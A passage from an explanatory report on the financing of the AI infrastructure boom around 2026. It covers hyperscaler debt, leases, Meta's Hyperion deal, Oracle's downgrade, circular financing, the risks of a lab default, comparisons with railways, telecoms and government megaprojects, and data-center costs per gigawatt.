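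S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published in August, also forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all five hyperscalers and SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. But S&P generally assumes that in 2028 revenue will grow faster and capex more slowly. Analysts have repeatedly expected capex growth to slow and then had to raise their estimates. Earlier in 2026, S&P thought the five companies' capex would reach $1 trillion by 2029, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). By December, the rating agency Moody's expected them and CoreWeave to pass $1 trillion in 2027. The recovery forecast for 2029 could easily come later for the same reason.

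### Bonds, shares and leases

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, predicted in its January 2026 bulletin *Financing the AI boom* that AI companies would have to fund more of their investment with debt. This shift had already begun, and it sped up that year.

| Source of money for the hyperscalers | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New debt as a share of capex | 9% in fiscal 2024 | 32% in the year to mid-2026 |
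| Bonds and other direct debt issued | $70 billion in all of 2025 | $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Large share sales | Almost none for years | $84.75 billion by Alphabet, June 2026 |
| Leases not yet on the balance sheet | $660 billion, as Moody's counted them by March 2026 | $1 trillion in mid-2026 |

By early June 2026, the five companies had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

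Alphabet's share sale was the largest ever by a listed company, a surprising choice for a business with so much advertising income. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, argues that Alphabet wanted to raise money before OpenAI and Anthropic went public and competed for the same investors. $40 billion of the total mainly covers taxes on employees' shares, so less is available for data centers than the headline amount suggests. Companies can still easily find buyers for the safest debt, though demand has weakened slightly. In Amazon's recent $25 billion bond sale, investors ordered 2.5 times the amount offered, down from 3.2 times in March.

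With a lease, someone else pays for the building and the hyperscaler pays rent for years. The landlord usually borrows from private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies without going through banks or the bond market. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers' extra computing to cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside capital covering more than half. It expected private credit to supply about $800 billion, four times as much as ordinary corporate bonds.

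The labs depend on this arrangement because they have no public credit rating and mostly can't borrow on this scale themselves. When OpenAI rents a data center from a hyperscaler, lenders rely on the hyperscaler to pay, even if it was built for OpenAI. Anthropic's loans for Google chips needed Broadcom's backing for the same reason.

FactSet says that rating agencies typically downgrade companies like the four strongest hyperscalers once net debt passes 1.0 to 1.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The hyperscalers' net debt is forecast to be $311 billion in fiscal 2027, which is 0.44 times their operating cash flow of $707 billion, used here as a rough substitute for those earnings. They could then borrow almost $400 billion more before the ratio reached 1.0, or $750 billion more before it reached 1.5. If the yearly shortfall stayed the size of 2026's, $400 billion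 would last another four years.

Whether the hyperscalers look lightly or heavily indebted depends mostly on how one treats their leases. Counting the $1 trillion of leases that haven't started as debt would raise the ratio to almost 1.9. This overstates the burden, since the rent is spread over many years and the new data centers will bring in revenue.

Repaying the lenders will eventually take revenue that doesn't exist yet. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI data centers coming into use in the United States from 2025 to 2032 would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue once mature. This assumes that half of revenue remains as operating cash flow and that investors require a 10% annual return. Other assumptions give estimates from $2.3 trillion to $6.7 trillion.

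### Microsoft and Oracle

In July 2026 FactSet expected free cash flow for the 2026 fiscal year to fall near or below zero at Amazon, Meta and Oracle, but to stay positive at Alphabet and Microsoft. S&P Global Ratings was more pessimistic in August, and in October The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Microsoft's fiscal year ended in June, before much of 2026's spending, which explains some of the disagreement about the company. Microsoft also relies more than the others on finance leases, which cash capex excludes, so its free cash flow is higher than if it had bought everything outright.

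Even so, Microsoft can afford its obligations. Every hyperscaler except Oracle has total debt of at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Those companies could have their credit ratings cut a few times and still borrow easily.

Oracle's debt is much higher relative to its earnings, and still growing, because the company has promised to build capacity for OpenAI. It borrowed $43 billion and sold $5 billion of shares in the year to May 2026, and it plans to raise about $40 billion more in the following year, half of it debt. It has also signed 15- to 19-year leases that start between fiscal 2027 and 2029 and total almost three times its planned capex for fiscal 2027.

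On July 9, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. It cited surging capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Another cut would make Oracle's bonds speculative grade, which many funds can't hold. Moody's rated Oracle one notch higher at the time but was considering a downgrade.

Oracle is much smaller than Microsoft, but OpenAI depends heavily on it for computing capacity. If lenders lose confidence in Oracle, OpenAI could lose some of that capacity even while Microsoft and Alphabet can borrow as much as they want.

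### Who owes what at Meta's Hyperion

Hyperion is a planned Meta campus of about two gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, uses it to show how a technology company can get a data center without adding the debt to its own accounts. The deal works in four steps:

1. Meta, which at first owned the whole project, sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
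2. The joint venture, called Beignet, owns the property. In October 2025 it borrowed $27 billion, which it must repay by 2049.
3. Meta is the only tenant. It will rent the campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases, and Beignet will use the rent to pay its lenders.
4. Meta can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal. Beignet then offers that part for sale, and if it fetches less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

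The promise in the last step is called a residual value guarantee. In a hypothetical case where the agreed minimum was $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. The lenders are therefore relying mainly on Meta, and S&P rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta's own.

Debt covers about 90% of Hyperion's $30 billion cost, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital at book value at the end of 2025. Meta will owe either the future rent or the guarantee, but its balance sheet includes neither.

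The $30 billion probably excludes most of the chips. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, equipping the whole campus would take about $76 billion. Outside lenders generally pay for buildings and power connections, while hyperscalers use more of their own money for chips. Lenders have good reason to prefer buildings, which keep their value longer. But servers and processors make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, so a growing share of spending goes to equipment that is hard to borrow against.

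Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta probably would have paid if it had borrowed in its own name. The difference adds over $5 billion during the life of the bond, which Meta will pay through higher rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the cost to protect its share price, because investors value it as a fast-growing software company rather than an owner of infrastructure. The Hyperion deal makes Meta look less indebted than it is, but it isn't evidence that Meta was short of credit.

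### Debts outside the accounts

The five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026, after Moody's adjustments to the published figures. They had also committed to $2.8 trillion of further spending, most of which Moody's does not count as debt, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The $2.8 trillion includes the $1 trillion of leases that have yet to start, and much of the rest is orders for chips, other equipment and energy.

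All of those commitments appear somewhere in company filings. But in October 2026 Mark Habib, S&P's head of digital infrastructure, told a London roundtable that the hyperscalers probably have other AI-linked debt that S&P can't see (Jones 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). He was referring to deals in which a hyperscaler effectively guarantees a large data center or a smaller AI company. If the hyperscaler doesn't report the guarantee and S&P doesn't rate the deal, S&P may never learn of it.

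Habib had no estimate of how much debt this might add, and he saw no need to change any ratings. He still considered disappointing profits the biggest risk to the hyperscalers. His warning is a good reason to treat published debt totals as minimums, but it doesn't show that the true totals are dangerous.

Lenders may also know too little about the loans they hold. A bank that plans to sell a data center loan to other investors has less reason to check it carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that some mortgage lenders are checking loans less carefully for this reason, as many did with home loans before 2008.

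### Suppliers that invest in their customers

AI companies depend on each other's finances through hidden guarantees and also through circular financing, in which a chipmaker or cloud company invests in a lab that then buys its products. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft. Under the same agreement, Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

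Critics say such deals make demand look stronger than it is, and Brian Judge, writing on interest.co.nz in 2026, complains that they "abound".

A cloud company's accounts can mislead when it invests in its own customers. Suppose it invests $5 billion in a lab, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $3 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue, which came from its own investment, and $2 billion of profit, because buying shares doesn't count as an expense. But its cash has fallen by $3 billion. Its shares in the lab may be worth far more than that if the lab does well, but it could lose the $3 billion if the lab fails.

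Defenders of these deals argue that suppliers have long helped customers pay for large purchases, and that doing so is harmless if the customer could pay anyway. This argument is strong in Anthropic's case. The $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia was at most half of the original $30 billion order, and Anthropic now takes in more than $15 billion from its customers in a single quarter. Microsoft's $5 billion is about a ninth of the roughly $45 billion that Anthropic has since committed to pay Microsoft. That $5 billion also bought shares in a company whose valuation has risen greatly.

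The defense of circular financing is weaker for OpenAI, which spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it depends more on investors to pay its suppliers. Across the industry, NVCA estimates that 30% of AI venture capital in 2025 was circular, which would mean most of the money came from elsewhere. Circular financing probably exaggerates demand somewhat, but it can't account for most of it.

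The greater danger is that suppliers that invest in their customers have more to lose when a customer fails. If a lab failed, a cloud company that had invested in it would lose both the value of its shares and the rent it expected from the lab.

### If a large lab could not pay

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 40%, or about $998 billion, of the $2.5 trillion that customers have promised to pay Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon for services not yet delivered. Anthropic's fixed commitments to its three cloud suppliers were at least $276 billion, so OpenAI's share could be around $700 billion if the two counts are comparable.

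No lab of this size has ever defaulted, but the contracts suggest who would lose money first if, for example, OpenAI could not pay:

- **OpenAI's shareholders** could lose everything, and some of them are also its suppliers.
- **The cloud companies** would lose future rent. They would still have to pay for the chips they had bought and the buildings they had leased, so the loss would be far worse for Oracle than for Microsoft.
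- **Owners of leased data centers** would lose tenants if the cloud companies cut back. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a hyperscaler with too much space may keep its own buildings full and leave the rented ones.
- **The lenders to those owners** would lose money once a building was worth less than its debt and no guarantee covered the difference.

A lab in trouble would probably first try to avoid bankruptcy by asking its suppliers to delay or shrink its contracts, and they might agree rather than lose their largest customer. Cloud companies could then cancel planned hardware purchases, which would pass some of the loss on to chipmakers.

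Heavy borrowing magnifies the building owners' losses. Loans typically cover 70% to 80% of the cost of data centers and their power connections. If owners borrowed $7.5 billion for a $10 billion building, a 25% fall in its value would wipe out their entire stake. A 40% fall would also cost the lenders $1.5 billion, a fifth of their money, unless the tenant had guaranteed the building's value, as Meta did.

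Moody's expects most of the technology giants to cope with more debt, and thinks much of the added risk will move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers. Stock market investors seem to have stopped treating data centers as a safe investment. Shares in listed data center owners used to move about half as much as the market, and now move about as much as the market does.

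The chips would probably find other users if OpenAI failed for reasons of its own, such as losing customers to a rival. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using perhaps 11% to 14% of the world's working AI compute, about as much as chipmakers sold every seven weeks that year. Rivals short of capacity would want the chips, especially if they had taken on OpenAI's customers, and that demand would make even a very large default easier to absorb. Older chips still rent well, and Moody's expects demand for AI computing to stay strong in 2027.

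A default caused by weak demand for AI would be much worse, because the other labs would be cutting back too. Rents would fall just as Oracle and the smaller cloud companies most needed new tenants, and the hyperscalers might face claims on several guarantees at once.

### How far the damage could spread

In January, before most of the year's borrowing, the BIS bulletin judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be "moderate". It added that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied, and that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh also thought it premature to call AI data centers a risk to the whole financial system, but he worried that a shock to one part of the industry could spread through its connected contracts.

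An AI bust could hurt the economy even if few lenders failed. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, describes two direct effects. People whose shares had lost value would spend less, and companies would buy fewer components and employ fewer builders. He finds the further damage from fragile financing much harder to assess.

Lenders are already treating strong and weak borrowers differently. By October 2026, debt from CoreWeave and similar companies had fallen to prices that signaled growing doubts about repayment, while Habib saw no major problem with the hyperscalers' ratings. S&P expects lenders to keep lending in 2027 but thinks weaker borrowers may have to pay more and could lose access to the market sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

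A credit squeeze could leave the labs with fewer and more expensive suppliers long before Microsoft or Alphabet runs out of money. The hyperscalers could buy some of the capacity that weaker companies could no longer finance. But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also develop their own AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic would then depend more on their rivals for the chips they train on.

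## How AI spending compares with earlier large technology bets

Defenders of AI spending compare it with the American railways, which at their peak took a larger share of the economy than AI does and helped transform the country, while critics compare it with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, which ended in a crash. People also compare it with government projects, including the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the interstate highways.

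| Project | Total cost in today's dollars | Peak yearly share of GDP | Years from start to peak | Life of the assets | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | about $200 billion, 1870–1893 | just under 6%, early 1870s | about 20, from 1850 | Decades | Private investors, helped by public land grants |
| Telecoms | about $900 billion, 1996–2000 | 1.0–1.5%, 2000 | 4 | Decades for fiber, less for electronics | Private investors |
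| Manhattan Project | about $40 billion | 0.4%, 1946 | 4 | Decades for the plants | Federal government |
| Apollo | $250–300 billion | 0.4%, 1966 | 6 | Most rockets and spacecraft flew once | Federal government |
| Interstate highways | very roughly $700 billion | about 0.5%, mid-1960s | 8 | Decades | Federal and state governments, largely from fuel taxes |
| AI (five hyperscalers' capex) | $1.5 trillion, 2023–2026 | 2.4% in 2026, still rising | 3 so far | A few years for chips, longer for buildings | Companies, their shareholders and lenders |

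The totals are rough conversions at consumer prices, except for the top of Apollo's range. The AI total includes some spending unrelated to AI.

### Checking the familiar numbers

Railroad investment approached 6% of GDP in the early 1870s but averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s, so the common claim that railways took 6% of GDP is about right only for the peak. Justin Fox of Bloomberg calculated these shares in an October 2025 column carried by Advisor Perspectives, dividing the economist Melville Ulmer's estimates of railroad investment by historical GDP. Railroads spent $420 million in 1871 and about $6.2 billion from 1870 to 1893, not counting land. The peak figure is uncertain because Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, considered the yearly figures from before 1910 less reliable than later ones.

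Estimates of peak telecom investment range from 1% of GDP (Kedrosky) to 1.2% (Slok) and 1.5% (Wachter and Wachter), probably because they define the industry differently. In Slok's data, the share rose only 0.4 percentage points during the boom, from about 0.8%. If it rose evenly from 1996 to 2000, telecom companies invested about $460 billion over that period ($900 billion in today's money), only a fifth of which was more than they would have invested at the old share.

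Published totals for Apollo's cost differ widely. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $257 billion in 2020 dollars. The Planetary Society's total includes facilities, salaries and overhead, and starts from $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time instead of $19.4 billion. The choice of price index makes a bigger difference. The Congressional Research Service multiplied the original dollars by five, while The Planetary Society multiplied them by ten, using NASA's own index of aerospace costs. Adjusting for ordinary consumer prices gives about $250 billion today. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost up to the first landing alone at about $290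 billion in 2025 dollars.

A comparison by the investor Tunguz gives higher peaks for the government projects, at 0.9% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.7% for Apollo. The 0.9% seems to be the bomb's entire cost divided by a single year's GDP. The Apollo figure works out to about $6 billion in 1966, twice what the program received that year, so it must include much of NASA's other work. Epoch AI's 0.8% for Apollo, quoted earlier, probably does too.

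The highway figure is the least reliable in the table. Tunguz puts highway spending at 2.0% of GDP in 1964, or about $14 billion. But the government's final estimate for the whole interstate system, made in 1991, was $128.9 billion over some 35 years. That averages less than $4 billion a year, or about 0.5% of 1964 GDP. The 2.0% probably covers all American road building.

### How the verdict changes with the yardstick

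The hyperscalers' capex for 2026, about $755 billion, can look enormous or fairly ordinary next to these projects.

| Yardstick | AI | Earlier project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $755 billion in 2026 | Apollo, $250–300 billion in all | AI is about three times as large |
| Dollars, scaled to today's economy | $755 billion in 2026 | The whole lunar effort, about $1.1 trillion | AI is almost a third smaller |
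| Peak share of GDP | 2.4% | Telecoms, 1.0–1.5% | AI is larger |
| Peak share of GDP | 2.4% | Railways, just under 6% | AI is less than half as large |
| Average share of GDP | 2.4%, for one year | Railways, 2.4% for two decades | Equal so far |
| Fastest yearly rise in share | 0.85 percentage points | Telecoms, about 0.15 points | AI is rising nearly six times as fast |

The second row starts from Dreier's calculation that Apollo and the missions that prepared for it would have cost $717 billion in 2020 if they had taken the same share of the economy as in the 1960s. The economy has grown by almost half since 2020.

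AI spending is therefore well below the railways' peak, but it matched their average in 2026. However, the 2.4% figure for AI includes spending abroad. The American part, about 1.7%, is still above Slok's peak for telecoms. Juniewicz's narrower count of American AI infrastructure, 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, is below that peak. Because this count leaves out most ordinary computing, it is probably fairer to compare it with the 0.4 percentage points that the telecom boom added to the industry's usual share.

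The 1990s boom also went well beyond telecoms. By Fox's count, American business investment in software and all information-processing equipment peaked at 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000. It was back to 4.4% by the second quarter of 2025, before most of the recent AI spending.

National shares also don't show how much depends on a few companies. Fox calculated that Oracle spent 46.5% of its revenue on capital expenditures over four quarters, higher than the share reached at any time in the 1990s by WorldCom, a telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002.

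### Adjusting for how long the assets last

Railroad assets lost value much more slowly than AI hardware does. Ulmer's estimates imply that railroad track, buildings and trains lost about 2% of their value a year, while Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware loses 25%. At those rates, $100 of railroad assets would be worth about $82 after ten years, and $100 of AI hardware would be worth about $6.

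A simple formula shows what this does to the comparison. If an industry invests a steady share of GDP, the value of everything it owns settles at:

assets ÷ GDP = yearly investment as a share of GDP ÷ (depreciation rate + growth rate of GDP)

With the economy growing 4% a year and railway assets depreciating 2% a year, the railways' annual investment of 2.4% of GDP would eventually build assets worth 2.4% ÷ (2% + 4%), or 40% of GDP. This is close to the actual figure for 1890, when the railroads' track and equipment were worth $5.8 billion, nearly 40% of GDP. The same 2.4% spent on AI hardware, which depreciates 25% a year, would build assets worth only 2.4% ÷ (25% + 4%), or about 8% of GDP.

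This comparison slightly understates what AI spending builds up, because only about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 goes to servers and processors. If the rest lost 5% of its value a year (an illustrative rate), the assets would level off at about 16% of GDP, still less than half of what the railways built up from the same spending.

The short life of AI hardware also makes AI spending harder to stop. Once the assets in the example had settled at 8% of GDP, about 86% of each year's spending would only replace old hardware, compared with a third for the railroads. A railroad that ran out of money could postpone most of its construction and keep running trains for years, but an AI lab that stopped getting new chips would soon fall behind its rivals.

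### What ended the railway boom

Railroad investment came in what Ulmer called "towering waves", and the troughs followed some of the worst depressions on record. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company could not sell enough bonds for a new railroad to the Pacific, and its failure set off a financial panic. Railroad investment fell from $420 million in 1871 to $105 million in 1875. It recovered to $433 million in 1893, then fell by almost 90% after another panic, to $48 million in 1896. From 1895 to 1898 the railroads spent too little to replace what wore out.

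The railroads themselves survived. According to Wachter and Wachter, the United States network grew from 164,000 miles of track in 1890 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916. About 63% of that track is now gone, but mostly because cars and highways took the traffic decades after the boom. They argue that the abandoned track does not show the original investment was a mistake, and note that GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

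They are right that the technology was valuable, although the tripling of GDP per person had many other causes. That growth also did little to help people who had bought railroad bonds before a panic. Bondholders need the railroad to earn enough to pay interest on time, whereas farmers who ship grain benefit even if the railroad goes bankrupt and new owners run the trains.

### The telecom crash and the unused fiber

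Telecom companies built networks for traffic that did not exist. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) says analysts kept repeating that internet traffic doubled every three months. An industry report later traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997 and a 1998 government report that drew partly on WorldCom's data. Apart from a spurt in 1995 and 1996, traffic had been doubling about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by 4,096, compared with eight at the actual rate.

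Fiber capacity grew even faster than the builders intended. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew about fivefold, and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity rose around 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold. According to the Richmond Fed, carriers cut their prices to win customers, and many could no longer cover their operating costs and repay the debt they had taken on to build their networks.

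Between March 2000 and September 2001, shares in makers of communications equipment fell 86%, wiping out $793 billion, according to the Dallas Fed. Shareholders in long-distance and other phone companies lost another $263 billion. The industry also owed $650 billion, which worried its lenders (InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*). The amount of real investment wasted was smaller than the share losses, because much of the lost value came from inflated share prices.

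A March 2001 study by the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that 35% of fiber was "lit", or connected to working equipment. It also measured average traffic at 3% of the capacity already switched on. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) identified this study as the source of the 3% in the common claim that carriers were using only 3% or 5% of their fiber after the crash. The 3% doesn't measure how many fibers sat idle, and the 5% seems to have come from confusing the two measures.

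Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers used an average of 10.7% of their working network capacity in 2002. The historical average was only 15%, because carriers design networks for the busiest moments, so by this measure the glut was real but not extreme.

Carriers used a much smaller share of potential capacity. According to Laser Focus World, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 10% of fibers carried any traffic, and that carriers used only 10% of the channels in those fibers. (One fiber can carry dozens of channels, each a different color of light.) That is about 1% of what the cables could have carried. TeleGeography's 10% for lit fiber is far below Merrill Lynch's 35%, and carriers kept their own figures private, so the true share in 2002 is uncertain.

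Much of the dark fiber was still a sensible purchase. Digging the trench and buying the right to cross people's land cost far more than the fiber itself, so a carrier could save money by laying hundreds of spare strands at once. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that companies did not physically build too many long-distance networks, and finds excess only when it also counts routes that carriers swapped with or leased from each other. This is compatible with 1% use because the paper measures miles of route, and each route could hold far more strands than anyone needed.

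Demand for the fiber did eventually arrive. American internet traffic grew 85% in 2002, during the bust, and Fox notes that people still use fiber from the boom. But even fiber can become obsolete. In 2002 the operators of the first transatlantic fiber cable shut it down because a single channel on a newer cable could carry almost 18 times as much as the entire old cable.

AI companies could not wait as long for demand as fiber owners could, because they spend most of their money on chips, which would lose most of their value during a five-year delay. A fiber owner, whose money went largely into trenches, would still have most of what it bought after the same delay.

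### When the government pays

The Manhattan Project and Apollo never had to earn a return. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government was the customer for both, and each had one clear goal, to build a bomb or to land on the Moon. Early planners expected the bomb to cost about $148 million, but it cost $2.2 billion. Congressional leaders approved the money while knowing almost nothing about the project, whereas a private company that spent about 15 times its early estimate would probably have lost its backers.

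Public funding can end when a program meets its goal. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell quickly. Once the astronauts had reached the Moon, NASA told Congress that the program's objectives "have been accomplished" and asked for no more money. AI development has no comparable endpoint, and companies expect to keep training new models for as long as customers will pay for better ones.

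Federal research on energy technology may be a better guide to AI spending than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, because it had to produce things that private customers would buy, as AI labs must. The Congressional Research Service, which compares all three, puts the cost of the energy research at $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years. Funding grew quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, then shrank through the 1980s as oil became cheap and the new technologies looked less competitive.

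The US government spends far less on AI directly than private investors do. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion of federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024: $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in other agreements. The 2024 total was about $5.9 billion, compared with roughly $110 billion of private AI investment. Most of the grants came from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, while the Department of Defense signed most of the contracts. The count excludes tax breaks and work by government staff, so it somewhat understates public support.

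In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up science with AI, and compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Federal AI spending in 2024 was only 0.02% of GDP, a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

A government program that matched Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would provide about $126 billion a year today. That is more than the roughly $79 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic will spend on compute in 2026, but less than half of what they are projected to spend in 2027. Public funding on Apollo's scale could not replace private money for long if compute spending kept growing at its recent pace.

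### Whether history sets a limit

AI spending is now 2.4% of GDP. The United States spent the same share on railways for two decades, and more than twice that share for a year or two, so the size of AI spending alone does not make it unsustainable.

Earlier booms ended at shares of GDP too different to suggest a natural limit, however. The railway boom of the early 1870s ended when investment was nearly 6% of GDP, the next big one in 1893 at a little under 3%, and the telecom boom at 1.0% to 1.5%. The builders had all borrowed heavily, and many could not repay their debts when lenders lost confidence or revenue fell short. Debt relative to revenue is therefore probably a better warning sign than investment as a share of GDP. By that measure, Oracle looks much closer than Microsoft to a telecom carrier of 2000.

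Unlike telecom capacity in 2001, AI capacity is in heavy use. Bandwidth prices were falling then, whereas H100 rental prices rose during 2026. Those higher prices are better evidence of demand than an industry's claim of a shortage, because customers are paying them. In 2002 the fiber industry's trade association predicted that bandwidth would run short within a year or so and that some callers would "not get dial tone", but it represented companies with fiber and equipment to sell. Rental prices could still fall, since much of the hardware on order will not start running until 2027 or later.

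A handful of famous booms is also too small a sample for estimating the odds of a crash. People remember the railways and the telecom bubble partly because they ended badly, and pay less attention to technologies that grew for decades without a collapse.

The past is a better guide to how fast investment can fall. Railroad investment fell by three quarters in the four years after 1871 and by almost nine tenths in the three years after 1893. Slok warns that AI spending could fall about as fast as it has risen, by around 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year. At that pace, it would drop from the 3.1% of GDP expected in 2027 to 1.4%, its 2025 level, in two years. A lab that survived could train on cheap secondhand chips for a while, but it would need someone to start buying new ones again within a few years.

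## How much hardware the money can buy through 2030

In late 2026, about $40 billion buys one gigawatt of AI data center. Filled with Nvidia's newest chips, it has the computing power of roughly 2.5 million H100s. The same money buys more computing power every year, but not enough to keep training runs growing at their past rate. If spending on hardware keeps rising 70% a year, the computing power that companies buy annually will grow about 24-fold to 41-fold between 2026 and 2030. The computing power used in frontier training runs would grow 625-fold over the same period if it continued its trend since 2020.

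### What a gigawatt costs

Builders measure data centers by electrical power because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein priced a one-gigawatt site filled with Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, at $39.5 billion, according to East Money's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The site holds about 3,557 racks, which are cabinets that each hold 72 chips and cost $7.5 million. Multiplying Bernstein's price for each part of a rack by the number of racks gives the first four rows of the table.

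| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, without their memory | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| Other parts of the racks | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
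| Total | $39.5 billion | 100% |

Electricity costs much less than depreciation. Even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $1.3 billion a year, while depreciation over six years comes to $6.6 billion a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh prices a smaller campus of 200 megawatts and arrives at a similar figure of $41 billion per gigawatt. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. About 167 of the 200 megawatts reach the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads use the rest.

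That overhead explains some of the disagreement between published figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt are much higher. Bank of America estimates $49 billion to $57 billion, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive has said $60 billion to $80 billion (The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*). Companies had announced plans for roughly 110 gigawatts by The Daily Star's count, which would cost $4.3 trillion at Bernstein's price and $7.7 trillion at the midpoint of Nvidia's range.

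In June, Bernstein estimated that a Rubin site would cost $47 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨* (2026). Four months later it cut the estimate by $8 billion, mostly because it expected cheaper memory and counted less storage. The chips and the site's computing capacity were unchanged.

All these figures may understate how much society has to build. According to suppliers cited in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* (Huang, 2026), most cost models count the electricity a data center uses but not the power plants and transmission lines that supply it. The cost of those plants and lines varies a lot between countries.

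### From gigawatts to computing power

A gigawatt of newer chips does far more computing than a gigawatt of older ones. One gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s (Nvidia's previous generation) to match 1.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's conversion. Bernstein's June figures give Rubin 2.1 times as much computing per gigawatt as the GB200, so a gigawatt of Rubin chips would match about 2.5 million H100s.

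| Site | Cost | H100-equivalents | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, 1.1 gigawatts | $35 billion | 0.7 million | $50,000 |
| One gigawatt of GB200s | $36.5 billion | 1.2 million | $30,000 |
| One gigawatt of Rubin chips | $39.5 billion | 2.5 million | $16,000 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimates for a real site built around Amazon's own chips. The other two use Bernstein's October costs. All three rows use the chips' theoretical top speed, but actual speed depends on the software and the job.

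If the hyperscalers spent all $755 billion of their 2026 capex on such sites, they would get about 20 gigawatts of capacity. That would hold the equivalent of 25 million H100s if the sites used GB200s, or 48 million if they used Rubin chips. The real amount is harder to estimate because part of the money went to warehouses, ordinary servers and sites that will open later.

A lab that rents needs the yearly cost instead. Epoch AI converts purchase prices into annual ones with a multiplier that covers both wear and the return investors require:

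yearly cost = 0.24 × servers and networking + 0.13 × buildings and power equipment + running costs

For Bernstein's Rubin site, with running costs of $0.9 billion, this gives 0.24 × $26.8 billion + 0.13 × $12.7 billion + $0.9 billion, or about $9 billion a year. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would cover five and a half gigawatts at that rate if its suppliers charged no more than their costs. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI's own estimate for a GB200 site is $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven.

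### How fast a dollar buys more

Epoch AI previously estimated that a dollar buys about 30% more AI computing each year, and it used that figure in its May 2026 projection. In a newer analysis of chip sales, it found an increase of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% (Epoch AI).

Performance per dollar barely improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. A trend fitted to three years with one big jump could easily be too high or too low for the rest of the decade. But performance per dollar also grew 49% a year over a longer period, from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025, which offers about 37 times as much.
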